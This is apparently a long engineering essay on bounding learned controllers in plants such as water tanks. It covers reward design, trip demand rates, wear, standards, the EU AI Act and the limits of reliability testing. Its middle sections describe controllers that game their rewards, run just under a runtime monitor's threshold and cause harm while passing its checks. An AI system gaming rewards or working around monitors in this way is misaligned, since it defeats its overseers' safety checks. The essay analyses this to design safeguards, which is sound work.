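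On a regional grid, lines and generators drop out without warning, and each outage may move the boundary of the recoverable region just when the monitor is using it. In 2021, Mehmood and colleagues described computing all reachable states as intractable for large nonlinear systems. Many monitors might also switch at once in response to the same disturbance, which would change the grid in a way that none of their separate models included. A monitor is therefore much easier to justify for one inverter with a proven droop controller than for a learned controller that directs a whole network.

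## What harm can a controller do while staying inside its limits?

The tank's runtime monitor accepts any command that keeps the level below 3.8 m. A controller can pass that check all year and still wear out the valve, disturb neighbouring equipment, or trigger the trip far more often than the owner's risk calculation assumes.

### Running close to the limit

The learned controller could hold the level at a reading of 3.65 m instead of 3.0 m and still stay below the monitor's switching level of 3.67 m. If the level sensor reads 0.25 m low, a reading of 3.0 m means the water is really at 3.25 m, which does no harm, but a reading of 3.65 m means it is at 3.9 m, where the trip acts. If the inlet valve jams fully open while the outlet is shut, the trip acts after 180 seconds starting from 3.0 m, but after 50 seconds starting from 3.65 m.

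The high level also keeps the 3.5 m alarm sounding all the time, so operators will ignore it or somebody will switch it off. Without the alarm, the tank overflows five times as often as the owner's target allows, even though the controller has sent no forbidden command.

*Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station* (Filipe, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar choice at a treatment works in Portugal, where pumps lift wastewater from a tank to the next treatment stage. A fuller tank saves energy because the pumps lift the water a shorter distance, but it leaves less room for a sudden inflow. The existing rules hold the level near 6 m. At 7.2 m an alarm triggers a bypass, which carries part of the inflow past some of the treatment, and at 8 m the tank overflows.

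Filipe and colleagues' learned controller varied the level according to the forecast inflow. In a 90-day case study, it used 16.7 per cent less electricity than the fixed rules and set off 97 per cent fewer alarms. Saving energy therefore does not have to increase danger. But they also found a trade-off between alarms and energy, so the result depends on how heavily the owner weights each.

### What the training rewards

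Keeping the water tank fuller might save money by allowing the pumps to be switched off when electricity is expensive. Suppose the reward rises by *a* for each extra metre of water and falls by *b* for each metre above the 3.8 m limit. If *b* is larger than *a*, the best level is exactly 3.8 m, and doubling *b* does not change it. If *b* is smaller than *a*, the best level is above the limit. *Learning the Optimal Power Flow* (2024) warns of this second case in power grids, where an agent may tolerate small violations if the penalties are too low. In practice, changes in outflow sometimes make the level overshoot, so a well-trained controller stays a little below 3.8 m, but only as far below as the penalty makes worthwhile.

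Heating controllers often have a reward of the same form. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), the reward always penalizes energy use but penalizes discomfort only below 20 °C or above 26 °C. Within that range, only the energy term has any effect, so in winter the reward there is highest at 20 °C.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, measured how close such a controller gets to its limits. In a simulated office building, holding both heating set points at the bottom of their permitted range cost $35.51 a day. A controller that learned only from its own experience reached $35.57, compared with $41.27 for the building's fixed schedule. Its reward ignored the temperature when rooms were empty. This did no harm because the test covered one mild summer day, when the building stayed comfortable anyway.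 Li and Zhang expect the best settings to move away from the boundary in colder weather. Controllers whose training began with records from the old schedule stopped at about $37, so the training data also affects how close a controller gets to its limits.

The downside of cutting costs was clearer in a water network. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained two controllers for six tanks on a simulator built from a utility's records. One was rewarded only for keeping the tank levels within bounds, and the other was also rewarded for cutting energy costs.

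| 330 test cases | Violations of level bounds | Total area outside the bounds | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical operation | 9,493 | 51,475 | – |
| Rewarded for levels only | 661 | 5,314 | 1.1% higher |
| Rewarded for levels and cost | 1,192 | 5,974 | 0.2% lower |

Both controllers did far better than historical operation. But adding the cost objective raised the number of violations by 80 per cent and the total area outside the bounds, which reflects their size and duration, by only 12 per cent. The extra violations were therefore probably slight, as expected of a controller that runs closer to its bounds. The reward may have encouraged this, since it penalised a tank equally however far its level was outside the bounds.

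*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, and distinguishes a flawed reward from a training environment with too few constraints. In an early process-control example, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), the reward depended only on the chosen action, so the designers had to add a separate risk signal for breaking a constraint. That signal covered only the first violation in a run because later ones did not affect the constraint as defined, although a plant owner would want the controller to avoid a second overflow too.

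### More demands on the same trip

Suppose that, when the controller runs at 3.65 m, small faults require a trip once a month, where the owner had assumed once in ten years. The trip system itself has not changed: its dangerous failure rate is still λ = 0.01 a year, staff still test it once a year, and its PFD is still 0.005.

The tank overflows if the trip has failed and a demand arrives before the next test reveals the fault. If the test is *u* years away when the trip fails, the chance of at least one demand in that time is 1 − e^(−*Du*), where *D* is the number of demands a year. The failure is equally likely at any point in the test interval *T*, so averaging over *u* from 0 to *T* gives

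overflows a year ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*))/(*DT*)].

The table gives no credit for the alarm in any row. Its last column shows the usual method of multiplying the demands by the PFD.

| Demands a year | Trip failures that meet a demand before the test | Overflows a year | Demands × PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.0037 | 0.005 |
| 12 | 92% | 0.0092 | 0.06 |
| 52 | 98% | 0.0098 | 0.26 |

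If demands rise from 0.1 to 12 a year, overflows become about 19 times as frequent, happening once in about 110 years instead of once in 2,000.

The usual method is wrong here because it predicts 0.06 overflows a year from a trip that fails only 0.01 times a year. If staff repair the trip after each overflow, overflows cannot outnumber trip failures. With monthly demands, a fault usually causes an overflow before the annual test can find it, so the overflow rate depends on how often the trip fails rather than the fraction of time it spends in a failed state. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, put the frequency of hazardous events at the demand rate times the PFD when demands are rare, and at no more than the trip's failure frequency when they are common.

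HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the simple formula for probability of failure on demand (PFD), λ*T*/2, to systems that face at most one demand a year and at most twice as many demands as tests. Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* calls the division between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary. The table supports this view, because the usual method's result is only about a third too high at one demand a year.

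The formula assumes a single trip with a constant failure rate, a test that finds every fault, demands that arrive at random, and a plant that stays shut down while staff repair the trip. The thesis *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Tveit, 2015) makes similar assumptions, and its calculated values agree with the formula to within about 4 per cent. Tveit also simulated a plant that keeps running during repairs, and its hazard rate kept rising with the demand rate.

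A learned controller may not place demands on the trip at random times. A mistake in its weights could cause twelve demands in one night and none for the rest of the year. If the trip has already failed, those twelve demands are little worse than one, provided somebody stops the plant after the first overflow. But each time the trip works, the second valve slams shut, which may raise its failure rate.

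By causing more demands, the controller can also leave the trip short of the standard without anyone altering the trip, because the requirements depend on how often it is needed. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, explain that IEC 61511 puts a trip with more than one demand a year in high-demand mode. The standard then permits either the PFD or the failure frequency per hour as the measure, but gives no rule for choosing between them. The tank's trip fails about 0.0000011 times an hour, which is in the SIL 1 range, although its PFD is in the SIL 2 range. A SIL 2 function in high-demand mode must also keep working after any single hardware fault, but the tank's trip has only one sensor and one valve.

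Testing more often only partly solves the problem. Monthly tests at the tank would reduce overflows from 0.0092 to 0.0037 a year, which is still more than seven times the figure for rare demands. In an example with a gas flare, Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that 20 demands a year would require 36 tests a year. They consider this unrealistic, partly because testing wears out the equipment.

### Wear and oscillation

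A controller can wear out equipment while the level stays far from any limit. If it switched the inlet between 40 and 60 per cent at every ten-second decision, the level would move by only about 5 mm, but the valve would travel the equivalent of 1,728 full strokes from shut to open each day. A valve built for 100,000 strokes would last 58 days. If the reward covers only the level, training won't discourage this.

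The wear then weakens the monitor, whose switching level is safe only if the valve closes as fast as it did when new.

Controllers that work well separately can also disturb each other. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) lists interaction between loops among the things engineers must consider for stable control, along with tuning, the time between samples, and changes in how strongly the plant responds. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself address stability.

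For example, suppose two tanks draw from the same supply main, and each has a learned controller that also tries to keep the main's pressure on target. At each decision, each controller moves its valve enough to correct 120 per cent of the error it measures. A controller working alone turns an error of 10 kilopascals into −2, then 0.4, and the pressure settles. Together they correct 240 per cent, so the error goes from 10 to −14, then 19.6, then −27, and keeps growing until the valves reach the ends of their range. Every valve opening they command is permitted, and a monitor that checks only the tank levels will not detect the swings in pressure.

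If each controller corrects only 60 per cent of the error, the pair behaves as one controller did before. But when one tank is out of service, the remaining controller leaves 40 per cent of the error after each decision instead of 20. Retraining can also make the pair unstable again, for example if a new version of one controller corrects 150 per cent, so engineers have to test each new version with the other controller running.

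### Slow drift and missing limits

Some harm builds up too slowly to show in any single command. If the tank develops a leak that grows by 0.0005 cubic metres a second each month, the controller opens the inlet slightly more each month and holds the level steady. After a year the tank is leaking over 500 cubic metres a day, and the inlet is open 12 percentage points wider than the outflow requires. A PID loop would mask the leak in the same way. To detect it, the owner needs to compare inflow and outflow every month, whichever controller runs the tank.

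Chemical plants have a similar problem with catalysts, which gradually lose activity. Bloor and colleagues describe a design in which a learning algorithm keeps updating the control model to follow this decline. This keeps production close to its optimum, but staff may take longer to notice the worn catalyst if nobody watches the updated values.

Limits cover only the hazards that somebody wrote down, and the way a conventional controller operated may have prevented others. Suppose the old controller let the level in a drinking-water tank fall and rise every day. This kept the water from stagnating, so nobody wrote a rule against stagnation. A learned controller that keeps the tank nearly full may let part of the water stagnate and lose its disinfectant without breaking any limit.

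At the Portuguese pumping station, a limit set only at the overflow level of 8 m would let a controller keep the tank's level above 7.2 m for days. The tank would never overflow, but part of the wastewater would skip some of its treatment the whole time. A trip can also cause harm, because both the shutdown and the restart may introduce hazardous events, as Lundteigen and Rausand note.

### Tighter limits and their price

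A rate limit reduces wear and slows down swings. If the inlet may move by at most 5 percentage points per decision, the controller that switches at every decision uses 432 strokes a day instead of 1,728. But if the limit also applied in an emergency, closing a fully open valve would take 200 seconds, and the level would rise by up to 0.5 m before it closed, instead of 0.05 m. The baseline controller's closing command therefore has to be exempt. A rate limit does not prevent slow drift, since a set point that rises by 1 cm an hour still climbs from 3.0 to 3.6 m in two and a half days. A cap on the cumulative change, like the one at the Korean air-handling plant, would stop it.

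A wear budget limits the valve's total movement. Spreading 100,000 strokes over ten years allows about 27 a day. The controller in the example would use those in 23 minutes, after which the PLC could switch to a PID loop that ignores small errors. Patel and colleagues tested a comparable limit by cutting the permitted changes from 96 a day to 12. In 40 test cases, violations of the level bounds rose from 239 to 471, and the cost saving fell from 0.56 to 0.25 per cent. Even with the tighter limit, there were fewer than half as many violations as under historical operation, which had 1,185.

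Margins keep the plant away from its limits. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) tightens each constraint during training by an amount called a backoff, ideally the smallest that keeps the true constraint satisfied with a chosen probability. Larger backoffs are safer but reduce performance. The tank's PLC could enforce an operating ceiling of 3.3 m. The controller would then probably hold the level close to 3.3 m, but the alarm would work again, and the trip would be 120 seconds away even with the inlet fully open. The tank would store 3.5 cubic metres less water, about a minute and a half of supply. In a plant that earns most at its limit, a margin could remove much of the gain that the owner bought the controller for.

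### Counting demands

The trip already reports its status to the operators' screen, so counting demands takes little extra work. The owner should decide in advance how to respond to each count. Two demands within a year would be strong evidence against the assumed demand rate, so a reasonable rule is to investigate after the first and withdraw the learned controller after a second within twelve months.

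A controller that causes 12 demands a year would then last about two months on average. During that time the trip has to work twice, with about a 0.6 per cent chance of failing at least once. The owner can react sooner by also counting how often the monitor intervenes and how long the level stays above 3.5 m.

The rule will sometimes remove a good controller because of a bad sensor, and the plant then loses the savings until staff find the cause. Counting only the demands that staff blame on the controller would avoid this, but would also let them attribute every demand to some other cause. For the same reason, installing new weights should not reset the count until engineers have shown that the new weights correct the fault.

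A successful trip is also evidence that the trip works. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, add that a demand can replace a test only if staff record it and make the necessary component checks. They also found that for a duplicated trip with a moderate number of demands, the usual PFD formulas greatly overstate the risk and the failure-frequency formulas may understate it. An owner who adds a second sensor and valve should therefore simulate the trip instead of relying on either set of formulas.

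### Any permitted sequence

In a hazard study of a conventional control loop, engineers usually consider what happens if the valve sticks open, sticks shut or stops responding. For a learned controller, they should assume that it can send any sequence of permitted commands at the worst possible time. They can then do the study without knowing the controller's weights, and the study stays valid after retraining as long as the permitted commands and the plant stay the same.

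| Permitted sequence | Possible harm at the tank | Added limit |
|---|---|---|
| Level held just below 3.67 m | Constant alarm, more trips | Operating ceiling of 3.3 m |
| Valve reverses at every decision | A worn valve that closes too slowly | Daily travel budget |
| Inlet almost shut during the morning peak | The town runs out of water | Baseline controller takes over at low level |
| Level constant for weeks | Stale water | A required daily fall in level |
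| Valve moves in step with the other tank's | Pressure swings in the main | Smaller corrections, tested with both controllers |

Engineers cannot examine every sequence. Even if the inlet had only 11 possible openings, 30 decisions in five minutes would allow about 10³¹ sequences, so the study has to concentrate on extremes, such as the fastest reversal and the slowest drift. Software can help search for other harmful sequences. *Adversarial Resilience Learning* (2018) trained agents to disturb a simulated power grid using only its ordinary controls. Any harmful sequence found this way justifies a new limit, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that none exists.

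The added limits will also block some commands that a good controller would have used, and they can conflict with each other, leaving no permitted command. Giving the controller fewer things to command reduces both problems. If it could also set the supply pump to one of 11 speeds, the number of possible sequences would be squared, and the study would have to cover every harmful combination of pump and valve.

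## What do standards and law now require?

Few binding rules mention learned controllers. The most detailed text on these controllers is a technical report that sets no requirements. The EU AI Act is binding, but it may not cover the tank's controller, because lawyers can read the relevant definition in two ways.

### Classes and usage levels

In January 2024, ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, usually known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and AI-controlled equipment that conventional safety functions protect. The tank is an example of the last. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information for engineers but no requirements. According to Nemko, a certification company, TR 5469 also does not link its categories to safety integrity levels (SILs).

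India adopted the same text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Clause 6 sorts AI by technology class and by usage level. The class describes how well engineers can develop and review the technology:

- For Class I, the existing functional-safety standards are enough. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand can qualify.
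- For Class II, the existing standards are only partly enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that close the gap.
- For Class III, nobody knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

One product can contain components of different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. The owner of the tank could argue that its network is Class II because engineers can test it across its whole range of inputs. That argument would be much harder to make for a network that controls a distillation column.

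The usage level describes what the AI does. The examples in the right-hand column apply the levels to the tank.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions | A neural network decides when to close the second inlet valve |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A neural network looks for signs of wear in that valve |
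| B1 | Helps only to develop the safety system, whose resulting function can decide automatically | A language model writes the trip's logic |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system, with no automated decision | A language model drafts test cases for the trip |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Is outside the safety function and has no effect on it, because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" | A language model summarises maintenance notes on an office computer |

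At levels A1 to C, Class I technology can follow the existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted method. At level D, the existing standards are enough for all three classes, and only at this level may the AI keep learning during operation. A neural network that can't be verified, or one that retrains daily, therefore fits the scheme only at level D.

### Is the tank's controller at level C or D?

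The scheme's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The controller can change that rate without altering the trip, for example by holding the tank level just below the monitor's threshold.

A separate computer is therefore not enough for level D. The scheme lists sandboxes and hypervisors, which are software barriers between programs, as examples of separation. They can stop the controller from overwriting another program's memory, but they don't stop it from requesting a fully open valve. The runtime monitor, the operating ceiling and the limit on valve travel have to provide the behaviour control.

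Read literally, "no impact" would rule out almost every controller, since even a conventional control loop affects how often a plant's safety trip must act. A more workable test would be whether any permitted sequence of commands can cause more demands on the trip than the owner assumed in the risk calculation. TR 5469 does not state this test or give a figure for how much segregation is sufficient.

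Some engineers already depart from the stricter reading. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that helps operators predict where leaked hydrogen will spread. The paper assigns the system to level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. But a note in TR 5469 places AI at level C if it clearly adds risk reduction and its failure is not critical. Better warnings might also change how often the shutdown has to act. The choice of level matters because a Class III network would be acceptable at level D but would have no accepted method at level C.

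The tank's trip and runtime monitor contain no AI, so they have no usage level and the ordinary standards apply to them. However, the monitor is an example of one of the measures TR 5469 lists for controlling AI, a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits.

### The drafts that may replace it

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used alongside functional-safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, according to the proposal for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 3 gives examples. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing the series, which still covers conventional safety functions around an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety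 and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft in May 2026, after its comment period closed on 11 April.

IEC 61508 is also under revision. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets a table in the software part of the current edition, from 2010, as advising against AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI can make software less simple, predictable and testable. The table row is headed "artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it may cover only AI that corrects faults while a system runs. The paper also reports that IEC 60880, for nuclear plants, and DO-178C, for aircraft, bar AI at high integrity levels. All these passages concern software within safety functions, so they would count against a learned trip at the tank but do not address a learned controller in the ordinary control system.

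The third edition addresses machine learning mainly by adopting the classes of TR 5469. The 2025 draft, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. It does not extend this to Class III software, although a note allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs such software. If the final text keeps this wording, the standard will still provide no way to use an unverifiable neural network in a safety function. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, engineers will not be able to apply it to Class II software until TS 22440 is published.

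Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). For an owner who keeps AI out of the safety system, the other changes may matter more. Part 2 adds requirements on common-cause failures, according to IEC. IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025) has an informative (non-mandatory) annex on keeping programs on one computer from disturbing each other's memory and timing.

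### When is a component a safety component?

Annex III, point 2, of the EU AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, make logging and human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An owner who trains a controller for its own plant, as in the tank example, is normally both the provider and the user.

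These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, does not include chemical plants in its list of covered infrastructure, so a column like the one at ENEOS would fall outside point 2 even if it were in Europe. It could still fall under separate rules for AI in products that need third-party assessment. The duties under those rules start in August 2028.

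The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a component can qualify as a safety component under Article 3(14) if its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, or if its failure would endanger health, safety or property. The second condition can include components not designed for safety. SRD takes this reading from the part of the Commission's draft guidelines that covers products, but Article 3(14) applies to the whole Act.

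Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, is narrower. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its two examples are fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure. A recital helps courts interpret a definition but cannot override it.

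The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway", since a system must meet several conditions at once. SRD thinks the guidelines as a whole considerably widen the high-risk rules.

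### A learned controller behind an independent trip

If the tank supplies drinking water to a European town, its sector is on the list, so the answer depends on whether the learned controller is a safety component.

The provider's wording partly determines whether the controller has a protective purpose. It has none if the provider's instructions describe it as holding an economical water level while separate equipment prevents overflows, but it probably has one if the provider promises in them that the controller prevents overflows. The engineers' phrase, "keep the level below 3.8 m", could be read either way, so the documents should state which equipment the plant relies on for safety.

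The effect of a failure is harder to judge because Article 3(14) does not specify whether other protections count. The owner can argue that the controller's failure alone endangers nobody, since the trip closes the second valve if the controller leaves the inlet open. But the trip fails on average once in 200 demands, and the tank would then overflow. Ignoring all other protections would make almost any control loop that could start an accident a safety component, which is hard to square with recital 55, while counting all of them could exempt even a dangerous component whose backup rarely works.

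The trip also protects against only one of the two dangers. If the controller keeps the inlet shut, the trip does not stop the tank from running dry, and a town without water may be unable to fight a fire. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, on the Commission's information site, explains the high-risk category partly by the threat to life and health and partly by the disruption that failures can cause. An owner who relies on independent protection therefore also needs a conventional fallback for a low level.

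With the trip and the low-level fallback in place, and no protective role in its documents, the tank's controller is probably not a safety component. It runs the process, whereas recital 55 describes equipment that protects the process. If either protection were missing, the controller would be more likely to count as a safety component. A learned alarm that warns of overflow would much more clearly be one, because it closely resembles the water-pressure example. The conventional trip and monitor are not AI systems, so the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them.

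An owner has few other ways to avoid the high-risk category. SRD notes that human oversight does not remove a system from it, and that authorities may assess several interacting AI components as one system. Splitting the controller into a forecasting model and a valve model would therefore not help. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes an exemption under Article 6(3) for listed systems that pose no significant risk. It is meant for work such as narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, so a controller that moves a valve every second is unlikely to qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must also document its reasoning before the system enters service.

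Even if the controller counts as high-risk, the Act does not require an independent trip. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but leaves the design to the provider.

### The United States

NIST has begun work on voluntary guidance for AI in critical infrastructure. In April, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile, or adapted version, of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The profile is meant to address deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. The note's examples include robots with redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, and plant monitoring that detects when conditions leave the range engineers verified. The tank's baseline controller and trip follow the same approach, but the note contains no requirements and does not discuss how separate such protections must be.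 In June 2026, the project's page (NIST, *Concept Note*) offered the note and a mailing list but no draft profile.

The binding American rules on separation apply to particular sectors. For the high-voltage grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issues mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. One of these, CIP-005, requires owners of the more important control systems to place networked equipment inside an electronic security perimeter. Outside connections must pass through identified access points, and the owner must record a reason for each permitted connection and deny all others by default.

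NERC's definitions cover programmable devices, including their software and data, whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They apply whether engineers wrote the software or trained it on data. A learned controller that sets a large power station's output could meet this test, while a model that recommends next month's maintenance probably would not. NERC's electronic security perimeter controls who may connect to covered devices, but it does not check whether a permitted command is sensible.

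Nuclear rules go further. The federal regulation 10 CFR 73.54 requires operators to protect digital systems connected with safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyberattacks. 10 CFR 50.55a(h) has long applied the 1991 edition of the standard IEEE 603 to reactor safety systems. Under that standard, credible failures in other systems and the actions that result from them must not prevent the safety system from working. If a single event can make ordinary control cause a dangerous condition and also disable the sensors that should detect it, the plant needs another means of protection, much as the tank's alarm and trip need their own level sensors.

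These rules restrict what any control system may do to a safety system, though they were not written with learned controllers in mind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been broadly revising its regulations since a presidential order in May 2025, so operators need to check the current wording.

### What is binding and what is not

| Text | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; infrastructure duties start on 2 December 2027 | Duties for AI that counts as a safety component |
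| NERC CIP standards | Binding on owners of covered grid equipment | Control over network connections |
| US nuclear regulations | Binding on reactor operators | Cybersecurity and independent safety systems |
| IEC 61508, 61511 and 62443 | Voluntary unless a law, licence or contract makes them binding | Methods for safety systems and security zones |
| TR 5469 | Information only | Technology classes and usage levels |
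| TS 22440 | Draft | Planned requirements for AI and functional safety |
| Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI | Non-binding; published as a draft | An interpretation that authorities will probably follow |
| CISA's December 2025 guidance | Voluntary | Advice on human oversight and fallbacks |
| NIST profile | Planned and voluntary | None yet |

A voluntary standard can have legal weight. American workplace rules for highly hazardous chemicals, for example, require employers to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice. An employer that ignores IEC 61511 may therefore have to justify what it did instead.

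None of these texts limits how many demands a learned controller may place on a trip, or specifies what evidence would show that it stays below such a limit. TR 5469 leaves "sufficient" segregation to the owner's judgement, and the EU definition does not say how much an independent trip counts in the controller's favour. The owner should at least be consistent about whether the controller affects safety. A safety file that puts the controller at level C because it affects the trip would be hard to reconcile with a legal assessment that calls it irrelevant to safety.

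## Can the boundary be justified without seeing inside the controller?

An owner who cannot predict a learned controller's commands can still try to show that the plant is safe with it. The usual way is to write an assurance case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the tank, the case has to show that the water stays within its limits whatever the controller requests, which requires five premises.

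| Premise | Evidence the owner can collect | How it could be false at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has listed every hazard | Hazard studies, incident records | Nobody thought of stale water |
| Every path from the controller to the plant passes through a check | Inspection of cables, accounts and network rules | A supplier's remote connection reaches the valve |
| The check is correct | Proof or exhaustive testing | An engineer typed 3.76 m instead of 3.67 m |
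| The check fails independently of the controller | Separate sensors, data and designers | One wrong drawing misled both design teams |
| The plant still behaves like its model | Regular measurements of valves and flows | A new pump delivers more water |

None of this evidence concerns the controller's weights. Mehmood and colleagues prove that if their stored-plan monitor is correct, the plant stays safe "regardless of the outputs" of the learned controller. "Safe" here means within the written constraints, so the proof depends on the list of hazards. It also depends on an accurate model of the plant, a requirement Mehmood and colleagues do not consider overly burdensome because conventional control theory has it too.

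Small doubts about the premises add up. If the owner is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25 per cent. To bring that maximum down to 1 per cent, the owner would have to be 99.8 per cent sure of each. A false premise removes the guarantee, but it does not necessarily cause an overflow, because the tank still has its alarm and trip.

### Why testing cannot replace the boundary

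The owner might hope to avoid this argument by running the controller until its record shows that it is safe. Suppose that control failures, meaning those that would overfill the tank without further protection, occur at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To claim with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, the owner needs a run that a controller with rate λ would survive only 1 time in 100:

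e^(−λ*t*) = 0.01, so *t* ≈ 4.6/λ.

The lowest failure rate that an owner may claim for an ordinary control system is one in 100,000 hours, close to the rate in the tank's risk calculation. Showing that a controller fails less often than this takes about 460,000 failure-free hours, or 53 years. One failure-free year shows only that the rate is below about 5 in 10,000 hours, which allows more than four failures a year. To show directly that the tank overflows less than once in 10,000 years, the owner would have to watch it for 46,000 years without an overflow.

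*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives a lower failure rate of 1.14 per 10,000 hours after a year without failure, but with only about 63 per cent confidence. Butler and Finelli mainly considered much stricter targets, such as a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single system at that level would run for over a million years on average before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

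They also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would meet the aircraft target. But finding the last of those 23 faults would take about 340,000 years of testing, because the remaining faults cause failures ever more rarely.

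Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar result by a different method. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program, they calculate that after *t*₀ hours without failure the chance of at least *t* more is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After one good year, the chance of a second is therefore 50 per cent, and the chance of ten more is 1 in 11. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the program would expect better odds, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements below one failure in a billion hours prompted their original paper. The tank's requirements are thousands of times less strict but still take decades to confirm.

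According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Engineers can test a bridge or pressure vessel at twice its normal load and infer that it will hold the normal load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of inputs rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. A neural network that behaves well with an input of 3.7 m may behave badly with one of 3.6 m.

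Running more copies of the controller or running them faster also has limits. A supplier with 53 tanks could collect 53 years of operation in one year, but only if every controller has the same weights and the tanks have similar water use. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the real tank could complete 460,000 hours in 19 days. Butler and Finelli accept that faster testing can work for slow systems, but the result describes how the controller behaves in the simulator. In the three-day energy trial described earlier, the learned controller's advantage disappeared on real equipment.

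The boundary makes the problem smaller because the control system, the alarm and the trip only have to meet the overflow target together. But this works only if the three fail independently.

### Why retraining restarts the count

Many reliability calculations assume that every repair works. Littlewood and Strigini object that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault could make the program. To be as confident as before the last failure, the owner has to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

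Retraining is a bigger change than most repairs. An engineer who corrects one line of a PLC program can often show which functions use that line. Retraining, however, can alter every weight and so change the controller's commands in states that the old version handled well. The old version's failure-free hours are therefore weak evidence about the new one.

The formula gives modest results for real installations. Yokogawa counted 840 hours of continuous control during the ENEOS controller's first 35 days. If "no problems" means no control failures, this shows with 99 per cent confidence only that the controller fails less than once in about 180 hours. A full year with a single version would improve the figure to about one in 1,900 hours, but Yokogawa's accounts conflict on whether one version ran that long. The team retrained the cooling controllers every day, so no version could run for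 more than 24 hours, which is enough to show only that it fails less than once in about five hours.

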